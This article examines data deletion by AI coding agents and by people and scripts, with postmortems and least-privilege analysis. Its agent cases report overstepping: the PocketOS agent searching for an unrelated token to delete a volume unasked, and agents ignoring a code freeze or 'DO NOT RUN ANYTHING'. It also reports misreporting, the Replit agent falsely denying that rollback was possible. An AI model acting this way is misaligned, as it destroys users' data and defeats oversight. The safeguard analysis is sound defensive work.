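# Data deleted by AI agents, and least-privilege access as a safeguard

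## What an AI agent can do on a computer, and what least privilege means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as computer commands, which other software carries out. Programmers use agents to write and test code, run servers and tidy up files, and this work requires the ability to change things on a real machine. Agents have used this ability to delete files, databases and backups that nobody asked them to delete. One way to limit the harm is least privilege, a computer security principle from the 1970s that each user or program should have only the rights its task needs.

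Data loss makes up a large part of the recorded harm from agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 did harm in real use. The harm was lost data in 32 of those 72, leaked data in ten, and an agent escaping its confinement in ten. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Both papers count only incidents that people noticed and recorded, not uneventful sessions, so neither shows how often such incidents happen.

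### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, which runs its commands and applies permission rules, is the harness. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are all harnesses for programming work. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's harness:

1. The user states a task in ordinary language. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the tools that the model may request.
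2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a particular command.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the output, error messages included, to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user instead of another request. One task can take hundreds of commands.

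The most important tool here is the shell, a text interface for starting any program on the computer. An agent with a shell can delete data by running the same deletion programs a person would, so it doesn't need a special "delete" function.

The model never touches the disk itself, so software could always intervene after the model proposes a deletion and before it happens. But nobody can read through the commands beforehand, because the agent in effect writes many small programs as it goes, each depending on the output of the last. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary phone app, whose code an analyst can inspect to find out which rights it needs.

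### Whose rights a command uses

When the harness starts a command, the operating system normally runs it under the account of the person who started the harness. The system then allows or refuses each request based on that account's permissions, with no information about the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the agent can do whatever the user can do from the command line. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in agents such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines. Every component of such an agent runs with the user's full privileges, and no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them.

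A small example shows how far this goes. Ana starts an agent in her project folder, `/home/ana/shop`, and asks it to clear out the old build files (files that the computer can regenerate from the source code). The model proposes:

`cd build; rm -rf *`

The first half moves into the folder `build`. The second half deletes everything there, including subfolders, without asking for confirmation or using a recycle bin. If `build` exists, Ana gets what she wanted.

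If an earlier step has already removed `build`, the `cd` fails. The shell prints an error, then runs the second half of the command in the `shop` folder, deleting the project's source code. Hidden files survive because `*` does not match names that begin with a dot. They include the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history. Ana can recover what she had committed to that history, but not what she wrote since. If the agent had been working in `/home/ana`, the same mistake would have deleted her documents, her photographs and every other project.

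In all these cases, the operating system checks whether Ana's account may change this folder, and each time it allows the change. Files that belong to other accounts are safe, as are most system files. However, Ana's account may also reach a shared network drive, a backup disk that she left plugged in, and any remote database for which her machine stores a credential (a password, key or token that gives its holder access). Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action could damage. Here, it includes everything Ana's account can alter, although her request concerned only one folder of disposable files.

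### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

This problem predates AI agents. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a person walks up to a door and it opens if that person is allowed in. Unix file permissions work like this. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential for that particular file, and the request succeeds or fails.

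Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates least privilege with two commands that copy a file, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. In the first, the shell passes `cp` the two file names. Because the user could have named any files, `cp` must be able to open every file the user can. In the second, the shell opens the two files itself and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` therefore needs access only to those two files, although in practice it too runs with all of the user's rights.

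Whenever an AI agent runs a shell command, the model writes names, such as file paths, and a program with broad access rights has to look them up. The `cp` command works the same way, since it receives file names as text and uses the user's permissions to open the files.

Broad access rights become more dangerous when a program holds them but someone else chooses which files it acts on. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to overwrite the file,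 but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also cannot keep a list of sensitive files, because someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra licence. Hardy traces the problem to the fact that the compiler acts for two parties, with some authority from each, and has no way to keep the two authorities apart. His remedy is to give the program a right to one specific file (a "capability") instead of a file name, which is similar to how the `cat` command works.

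An agent is a deputy in this sense. Its rights come from the user, but the text that steers it comes from both the user and whatever it reads, such as web pages, bug reports and manuals. An attacker who plants an instruction in that material, which is called prompt injection, can use the user's rights without having any of their own. Hardy's compiler took only a file name from outside, whereas an agent takes in whole sentences and often has to act on them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns how to use a tool by following its documentation. Hardy's remedy also assumes that someone knows which files the job will need, which is harder to know for a general-purpose agent because it has no fixed minimum set of rights.

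### Least privilege and two companion principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the standard wording of the principle, one of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit they name is that the principle "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also makes improper use of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. In Ana's case, least privilege would mean running the cleanup under an account that can change only the `build` folder.

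Two more of the eight principles bear directly on agents.

Under fail-safe defaults, an agent starts with no access, and the rules list what it may do. The alternative is to permit everything and list what is forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer the first approach because its mistakes do less harm and are found sooner. If a list of permitted commands omits a harmless one, the agent is refused, and somebody notices within minutes and adds the command. A destructive command missing from a list of forbidden ones will run, and the gap may stay hidden until files are missing.

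Separation of privilege means that a lock needs two keys, held by different people or programs. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" explains that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to defeat it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. An agent might be allowed to request the deletion of a database, while only a person with a separate credential can confirm it. The credential has to be out of the agent's reach. If it is in a file on the same laptop, readable from the same account, the agent can confirm the deletion itself.

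Saltzer and Schroeder thought these principles were most useful as warnings, not as absolute rules. In their view, a design that breaks one needs a careful look, but the designer may conclude that the problem is unimportant.

Their wording leaves open whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, a question that matters a lot for agents. Miller and Shapiro raise this question and find an enormous difference between the two. Permission is what a setting or rule nominally allows, while authority is what a program can actually bring about by any route open to it. If Alice may read a file and sends copies to Bob, who may not, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission.

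An agent's authority can easily exceed its permissions. Claude Code accepts a rule that blocks every call beginning with `rm`, but an agent under that rule can still delete a folder if it may write and run a short Python script. An agent that can read a token in a stray file also gains whatever access the token grants, which is how the deletion of the live customer database at the software company PocketOS became possible. Saltzer and Schroeder note that to find out whether a user could get at a file, one must look beyond current permissions and ask whether he could change the rules about that file, and then whether he could change who may change them. The same question applies to an agent that can edit its own settings file. The blast radius depends on authority, so an estimate based only on permission settings can be far too small.

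### An instruction and an access limit

A user who worries about deletion can write "do not delete anything" in the prompt, or set up the system so that any attempt to delete fails.

A written instruction becomes part of the model's input, where it makes some outputs less likely. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in the prompt or in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing guidance that the harness loads in every session, shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that training a model never to do something also yields only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. They imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. If that model made 100 such decisions and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision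 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but agents do run many commands.

An agent can also lose its instructions during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out detailed instructions from early in the session. Agents also sometimes fail to follow instructions they still have. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

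An access limit applies whatever the model outputs. If the model proposes a deletion that the limit forbids and the harness passes it on, the command returns an error. UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions describe such limits as ones that "hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

Several programs can enforce the limit, and each covers different actions. A guide from the University of Vermont describes how this works in Claude Code. The harness checks permission rules before any tool runs. The core of the operating system enforces a sandbox around shell commands and applies the same limits to every program those commands start. The sandbox does not cover the harness's built-in tool for reading files. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox likewise applies only to its own shell tool, and that external tools the user connects must enforce their own restrictions. For a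 remote database, the server enforces the effective limit by checking what the agent's credential allows.

An access limit blocks a command regardless of why the agent issued it, so it works against both mistakes and attacks. Both are common in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, which classes 27 of its 67 coding-agent incidents as "untrusted instruction", 21 as "wrong target" and only six as "instruction disregard". These proportions are rough guides at best, because 89 of the 199 incidents in the full catalogue are attacks that researchers staged on shipped products. Still, the "wrong target" incidents point to a weakness in relying on instructions. A model that has mixed up two folders can try to follow "delete only the old files" and delete the new ones. An access limit that prevents it from deleting the new files would stop that command.

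Narrow rights don't improve the agent's choices. The model in Ana's example would still propose the same faulty command. The system would refuse it, and the error message would become part of the next prompt. The model might well then look for another way to finish the task, so a limit that leaves another route open may only delay the loss. Narrow rights also hinder legitimate work, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat access and performance as a trade-off that someone has to settle for each task. Some tasks also require deleting data. An agent that removes expired customer records must have the right to delete customer records, and least privilege doesn't stop it from deleting the wrong ones.

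## Data deleted by people and scripts with broad rights

Staff and maintenance scripts have wiped live systems with no AI involved. After such incidents, GitLab, Kyoto University, Atlassian and Google Cloud each published a postmortem, a technical account of what went wrong. The incidents had four different causes: a command typed on the wrong server, a script that broke while it was running, a working script given the wrong input, and a blank setting that scheduled a deletion a year ahead. The organisations know the details better than anyone, but they also have reputations to protect.

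### GitLab: a command on the wrong server

In January 2017 GitLab.com, a website where programmers store and discuss code, ran on one main database server, the primary. A second server, the replica, continuously copied the primary's changes so it could take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer erased the primary's data while trying to repair the replica.

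The database was under heavy load that evening, partly from spam and partly from a background job that was removing a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. The replica fell so far behind that the primary had deleted change records the replica still needed. To repair the replica, the engineers had to empty its data directory and copy the whole database from the primary again. One of them emptied the directory, but the copying program then hung without a useful message. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear.

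At about 23:30 UTC, after several changes to the settings, an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files behind and wiped the directory again, but this time the command ran on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

GitLab then went through its backups:

- The replica was no use, because the engineers had just emptied it.
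- The daily database export had been failing. It used a version 9.2 tool on a version 9.6 database, and the receiving mail server had rejected the error emails. The storage that should have held the exports was empty.
- GitLab had not switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots (saved states of a whole disk) for the database servers, because it assumed that the other methods were enough.
- A separate daily snapshot fed staging, the copy of the system on which engineers try out changes. The latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old. However, an engineer had taken an extra one at 17:20 to get fresh data for a test.

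That extra snapshot reduced the loss from almost a day of changes to just over six hours. GitLab estimates that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived, so GitLab could recreate the missing projects in a basic form. Copying the database back from staging's slow disks took around 18 hours. Nobody had tested the daily export regularly, because nobody was responsible for it.

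### Kyoto University: a script changed while it ran

A backup script on Kyoto University's supercomputer also deleted its own log files when they were more than ten days old. In December 2021 the supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), released an improved version. According to HPE's letter of apology, which The Stack quotes in translation, the update renamed a variable in the deletion command to make the script easier to read. HPE then overwrote the old script with the new one while the old one was still running.

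The shell reads a script piece by piece while running it, so it continued from partway through the new text, which used unset variables. A shell normally treats an unset variable as empty, so a path such as `/data/$LOGS` becomes `/data/`, the folder above the intended one. Something like this probably happened at Kyoto, where the command that should have searched the log directory searched `/LARGE0`, a storage area full of research files, and deleted the old ones.

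The deletion lasted about 43 hours. Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports a loss of about 77 TB, or 34 million files, from 14 research groups. Four of the groups could not restore their files from backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*, which draws on the university's Japanese statement, reports that about 28 TB had no backup and that about 8 TB of actual research data was permanently lost.

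The backup was a mirror that the system periodically synchronised with the original, so when a file was deleted from `/LARGE0`, the next synchronisation removed it from the mirror too. According to the university's statement, translated in Gizchina's *Japan's Kyoto University Lost 77TB Important Data* (2021), areas where the backup ran after the deletion could not be recovered. The university's notices give no restoration time for the rest.

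HPE accepted full responsibility. In Kyoto University's *Annual Report for FY 2021*, the director of the computing centre names human error by the supplier's engineer as the direct cause but also faults the centre's own management of the system. After backups resumed at the end of January 2022, the mirror kept each deleted file for about a week. According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, the centre had also replaced the faulty step with one that deletes nothing.

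### Atlassian: a working script with the wrong list

Atlassian sells Jira, Confluence and other workplace software, which each customer uses through its own online site. In April 2022 the company wanted to remove an outdated add-on, Insight, from the sites that still had it. According to the company's review (Atlassian, 2022), the team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the Insight installations.

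The programming interface (API) that carried out the deletion accepted identifiers for both apps and sites. It deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a site. The script also had two modes. According to Atlassian's chief technology officer, quoted in TechRadar (2022), one marked data for deletion, so that staff could still recover it, and the other deleted it permanently for legal compliance. The team ran the script in the wrong mode and with the wrong list.

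Atlassian had made three checks beforehand, and the mistake passed all of them:

1. Colleagues reviewed the script, but they looked at which API it called and how, not at the identifiers.
2. The team tested it in staging, where the identifiers did not exist, so the test could not show what they referred to.
3. The team ran it on 30 live sites, and it removed only the add-on. Those 30 identifiers came from an earlier, correct list.

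The next run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. It also erased the contact details that Atlassian needed to reach those customers, and many of them could not file a support request because the form required a valid site address.

Atlassian kept backups for 30 days and could return a database to any moment in that period, so it lost no more than five minutes of each customer's data. Getting the sites running again was slow because the company had procedures for restoring one site, but not for restoring hundreds that shared databases with sites still in use. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method, which reused the old identifiers, took about 30 steps and 12 hours per site. The first customers returned on 8 April, three days after the deletion, and the last on 18 April.

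### UniSuper: a deletion set a year in advance

In May 2024, Google's own software deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. UniSuper ran many of its systems in this private cloud, a set of Google computing resources reserved for one customer.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff used an internal tool to create the private cloud and left one parameter blank. The tool applied a default that the staff did not know about, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. UniSuper received no notice because the deletion came from an internal setting, whereas a deletion requested by the customer would have triggered a notification first. Google Cloud says its staff followed internal control protocols.

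Accounts differ on how far the deletion reached. UniSuper (2024), in a joint statement with Google Cloud, describes duplicate systems in two geographies and a deletion that removed both. Google Cloud's later account describes one private cloud in one region, spread across two zones. In both accounts, the duplication gave no protection because one deletion covered all of it.

Separate backups survived. UniSuper credits the recovery to copies held by another provider, while Google Cloud credits copies in its own storage service and third-party backup software. The two companies worked around the clock for several days to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. In iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024), UniSuper's chief executive promised that services would return gradually from 9 May, at first showing account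 balances as of 29 April. DatacenterDynamics describes the outage as week-long. Neither company says how much data was lost, and UniSuper writes only that its backups minimised the loss.

### Deletions by hand and by script

| | GitLab, 2017 | Kyoto University, 2021 | Atlassian, 2022 | UniSuper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended action** | Empty the replica's data directory | Delete old backup logs | Remove an add-on from customers' sites | Create a private cloud |
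| **Actual action** | Emptied the primary's data directory | Deleted research files | Deleted entire sites | Created a private cloud that expired after a year |
| **Rights that allowed it** | Engineer could delete database files on both servers | Script could delete files of every affected group | Script could permanently delete both add-ons and sites | Google's system could delete a customer's cloud at the end of its term |
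| **Missing check** | Which server the command would run on | Whether the script was still running and its variables had values | Whether each identifier meant an add-on or a site | Whether the customer wanted the deletion |
| **Data lost** | Over six hours of database changes | About 77 TB at first; four of 14 groups had no usable backup | Five minutes of changes at most | No figure published |
| **Restoration** | About 18 hours | No time published | 3 to 14 days | Several days |

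A person made the original mistake in all four cases. In the three that involved automation, though, the deletion began later, when nobody was watching. The GitLab engineer saw the error almost at once and could stop the command, while the script at Kyoto University deleted files for most of two days.

Atlassian's script was much quicker, and the company's monitoring didn't detect the deletions because the script used a standard deletion process. The first customer complaint arrived eight minutes after the script started. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. It finished 16 minutes before Atlassian declared a major incident.

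Scripts are safer than typed commands in one respect, because other people can review them before they run. A colleague could have caught GitLab's mistake only by looking at the same screen at the right moment. Atlassian's reviewers had enough time, but they reviewed only the code, and the error was in the list. Kyoto's supplier replaced a script file during a run, which was dangerous even if the new script was correct, so a reviewer would have had to examine the installation procedure too.

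### Would least privilege have prevented the losses?

The Kyoto University case is the strongest argument for least privilege. The backup script had to read research files and delete old logs, but it had no need to delete research files. If HPE had run the log cleanup under an account that could change only the log directory, the faulty command would have produced error messages and deleted no research files. Backup programs often run with full administrator rights because they have to read everyone's files, but they can be given the right to read files without the right to delete them.

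Narrower rights would probably have worked at Atlassian too. The job was to remove an add-on, so a credential valid only for deleting add-ons would have made the API refuse every site identifier. Atlassian moved in this direction, reporting in a November 2022 progress update that it had reduced the number of services that can carry out deletions. But the same narrow credential would have let the script delete the wrong add-ons if the list had named them. The company's main remedy was therefore to make deletion reversible for a set period (soft delete) and to run deletions on a few sites before the rest. The trial on 30 sites shows that staged execution can fail if the first stage uses a different list from the later ones.

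Limiting access would have been harder at GitLab. The engineer needed the right to delete a database directory, because that was the task at 23:30. A credential that worked only on the replica would have blocked the command. But the engineers were also changing settings on the primary and restarting it during the same repair, so they needed powerful access to both servers. Any restriction would also have to follow the server's role rather than the machine, because a replica can take over as the primary. A simpler safeguard would have been a small script that checks the server's current role before deleting and stops if it is the primary.

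GitLab chose clearer labels for its servers and better recovery "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It reasoned that a safer version of `rm` would guard against one kind of accident but leave many other ways to lose data. This is a good argument against blocking individual commands, but a weaker one against limiting credentials to one server, which would stop any destructive command on the other. GitLab does not discuss limiting credentials this way.

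Least privilege would have done very little to protect UniSuper. The Google staff needed the right to create private clouds, and the system that removed expired ones needed the right to delete them. Neither had an obviously excessive permission. But the blank parameter let the staff cause a deletion without knowing it. The tool should have rejected the blank or treated it as "no end date". Requiring UniSuper to confirm the deletion beforehand would also have worked, and it would have caught unwanted expiries with other causes.

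Narrower rights would have prevented one of the four losses and probably a second. They could have prevented a third only if GitLab had tailored them to a single step of an emergency repair. Once the data was gone, recovery depended on having a copy that the same mistake could not reach. GitLab, Kyoto University and UniSuper each had a second copy that the mistake could reach. Atlassian deleted 883 sites but lost only minutes of data because its backups were out of reach.

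In all four cases the access controls worked as configured, and the operators had authorised the person or program that did the damage. A deletion by an AI agent therefore does not by itself show that the model was unusually unreliable. That judgement also depends on what a tired engineer or a faulty script could have destroyed with the same credential. These four well-documented accidents show that one wrong server name or blank field can cause a major loss even with no agent connected, but not whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people do.

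## Data deleted by AI agents since 2025

AI agents have since wiped live databases, cloud systems and finished work in much the same ways. There is less evidence for these cases than for the four accidents above, because most were described by only one person, who posted about the loss online soon afterwards. PocketOS is an exception because the customer and the hosting company both published detailed accounts that agree on the main facts. This section covers only a handful of cases that drew attention, whereas *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports.

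### PocketOS: a live database gone in nine seconds

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car hire firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It ran its systems on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used the harness Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. Railway published its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on 28 April, after the data had been recovered.

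The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a Railway credential to delete a volume, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he had no idea it could do more. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token had the widest scope Railway offers, so it was valid for everything in the account.

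The agent then used `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a single instruction:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The instruction identified the volume only by an ID, with nothing to show that it belonged to production rather than staging. Railway's API checked the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. On Railway's website, the customer would have had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the agent had used an older route into the API that lacked this delay. By Crane's count, the whole process took nine seconds.

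That volume's backups disappeared too. Crane blames the storage arrangement, quoting a line in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab instead says the deletion also spread to the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made the backups look unavailable. Either way, PocketOS could see no usable backup newer than three months.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up in the past three months, although their accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the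 data.

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Cooper mentions the customer's own backups and "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site, but does not specify which he used. It is also unclear when he learned of the problem, because Crane's first article quotes a reply from Cooper on X but also includes Crane's complaint that Cooper had not responded publicly. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

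Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It then listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not asked for. Crane calls this a written confession. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, objects that a language model cannot report on its own reasoning. The rules were in the model's input, so an accusing question would produce a plausible account of breaking them whatever had happened. The reply fits the recorded request, but it is weak evidence of why the model issued it.

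Press versions differ from these first-hand accounts on several points:

- **The task:** Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) has the agent misreading a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane mentions no such command.
- **The date:** Leib places the deletion on Saturday, but Crane's own timeline puts it on Friday, as does Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.
- **The outage:** An entry in an incident monitor, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, gives a 30-hour outage. Thirty hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer when he wrote. His customers were already working again, with gaps in their records.
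- **The loss:** Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. That was the position before Railway's restoration.

### Other live systems

**Replit and SaaStr, July 2025.** Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit by describing to its agent what he wanted. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent could run commands on the application's live database and deleted its contents despite the freeze. Lemkin reported losing records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him he could not restore an earlier version of the database, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The details of the session come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive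 publicly acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

**Amazon Kiro, December 2025.** Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times first reported the incident, and Nolan (2026) summarises its story in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The reported harm was lost service, not lost data. Amazon accepts that engineers were using Kiro but attributes the outage to "user error".

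In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs **DataTalks.Club**, an online community for learning data skills, was updating a new website with Claude Code, which also had access to his existing course platform. Software that automatically sets up cloud systems normally relies on a record of what it has built to tell live systems from leftover copies. Nolan traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell what was real from what was safe to delete. It destroyed the live network, the services and the database with years of course data instead of the duplicates. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Nuked a Developer's Production Database and 2.5 Years of Records*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the database's snapshots were also deleted. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS support. The story rests mainly on his own account,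 though he has little reason to flatter himself in it.

**Claude Opus 5 and Supabase, July 2026.** A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's production database, hosted on Supabase, so that it could help rework the site's comparison pages. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the developer also let it explore the code, run commands and repair problems with the database's structure by itself.

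The deletion came from Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Each change is a migration, a file of database commands, and together the files show how the structure developed. The command `prisma migrate diff` can use these files to work out how two versions differ. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why this is risky:

1. To find out what structure the migrations produce, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database to run them in.
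2. Prisma usually creates one itself. Some hosting services don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address.
3. Prisma wipes whatever database it finds at that address, without asking.
4. It then runs the migrations there from the beginning.

The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database, and Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding the tables from outdated migrations. The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, their reviews, almost 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison setups. The tables for blog posts and API keys were lost entirely because the old migrations did not include them.

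A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and traces the report to the developer's Reddit post. All the published details depend on that post, although Madden confirms that Prisma would have behaved this way. As with Atlassian's script, the command worked as designed but was given the wrong value.

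Two less prominent cases involve the same kind of access. Madden cites a bug report in which an agent, asked to change one field, dropped 87 tables. The project's settings file pointed at production, and the database tool did not check this. In the second case, a user was running Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, Google's harness, to investigate a problem with administrator access. The user stopped the agent's command after it failed to connect, then found the whole Supabase database empty. *Critical Bug Report*, the user's post on Google's developer forum, quotes no log and relies on the agent's explanation that it had tried to reset a password and deleted everything in the process. The user had only a few active clients but had to restore their information by hand. If the report is accurate, these accidents are not limited to Claude.

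### Files on disks and servers

In September 2026, an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds through Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer. Some programming tools create junctions automatically so that several projects can share one copy of a library.

Suppose `C:\work\old` contains a junction called `photos`, which leads to `D:\Photos`. A user asks an agent to delete `C:\work\old` and everything in it. A careful deletion program removes the junction and leaves `D:\Photos` alone, but a program that treats the junction as a normal folder deletes the photographs first. Every path it handles still starts with `C:\work\old`, so someone reading the command would see no sign that it affects another disk. Windows allows the deletion for the same reason that Ana's system did.

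The files were deleted at an average of about 466 a second, so even someone who reacted within a second or two, as the GitLab engineer did, would have lost several hundred.

In October 2026, a Swedish television production lost a finished season to an AI agent that had unsupervised access to the production server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that months of work were lost and that the show cannot air. In another case, an agent deleted the legal scholar William Baude's lecture notes, but he recovered them from Dropbox, a service that keeps copies of a user's files online.

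### The dispute over blame

Crane blames his suppliers. He had paid for what he considered the best model on the market and written explicit safety rules into the project's settings. He points out that Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. He also lists earlier failures. In December 2025, a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. An agent had acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then run more commands.

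Crane's broader complaint is about the design of Railway's platform. A single request could erase a production volume, the token for managing domains could also delete databases, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway had been promoting a way to connect agents to its platform, including in a post the day before the deletion. Crane concludes that the systems an agent connects to must enforce its limits, because a prompt cannot.

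The Daily WTF accepts much of this but also blames PocketOS, which left a powerful token where an agent could find it, did not check what the token allowed, and overlooked a documented warning about backups. The three-month-old copy suggests that the company once kept independent backups and then stopped. According to Cursor's documentation, its guardrails for other companies' tools consist of asking a person to approve each action, and users can switch this off. The Daily WTF also cites Crane's list of earlier accidents against him, since it shows that the danger was well known. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also partly blames the decision to give the agent access to production.

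Crane's account only partly supports this last charge. He describes an agent that was working in staging and reached production through a token it had found. By his account, PocketOS never decided to give the agent access to production, but it did leave the token where the agent could find it. The Daily WTF also assumes that PocketOS kept the token with its source code, whereas Crane says only that it was in an unrelated file, and Railway says only that it was on the user's machine. The criticism about backups is harder to answer, because a recent copy held by another company would have spared PocketOS most of that Saturday's disruption, whatever had caused the deletion.

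Railway's defence is that the request was authenticated. It came with a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from a person or an automated script. Companies rely on this behaviour because a script that updates a system at night cannot respond to a confirmation prompt. The Daily WTF, otherwise critical of Railway, agrees that most cloud providers do the same and that the proper protection is a token with narrow permissions, stored safely. But a valid token shows only that the sender has it, not that its owner wants the volume deleted. Railway had already recognised this difference on its website, where it delayed deletions even when logged-in users clicked the button themselves.

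The two sides also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane claims that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a token and found no step for choosing its permissions, which depended on where on the website the user started. Even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. Crane was therefore wrong that every token gives complete control, but largely right about his own case, because a token that could change domains in production could also delete production volumes.

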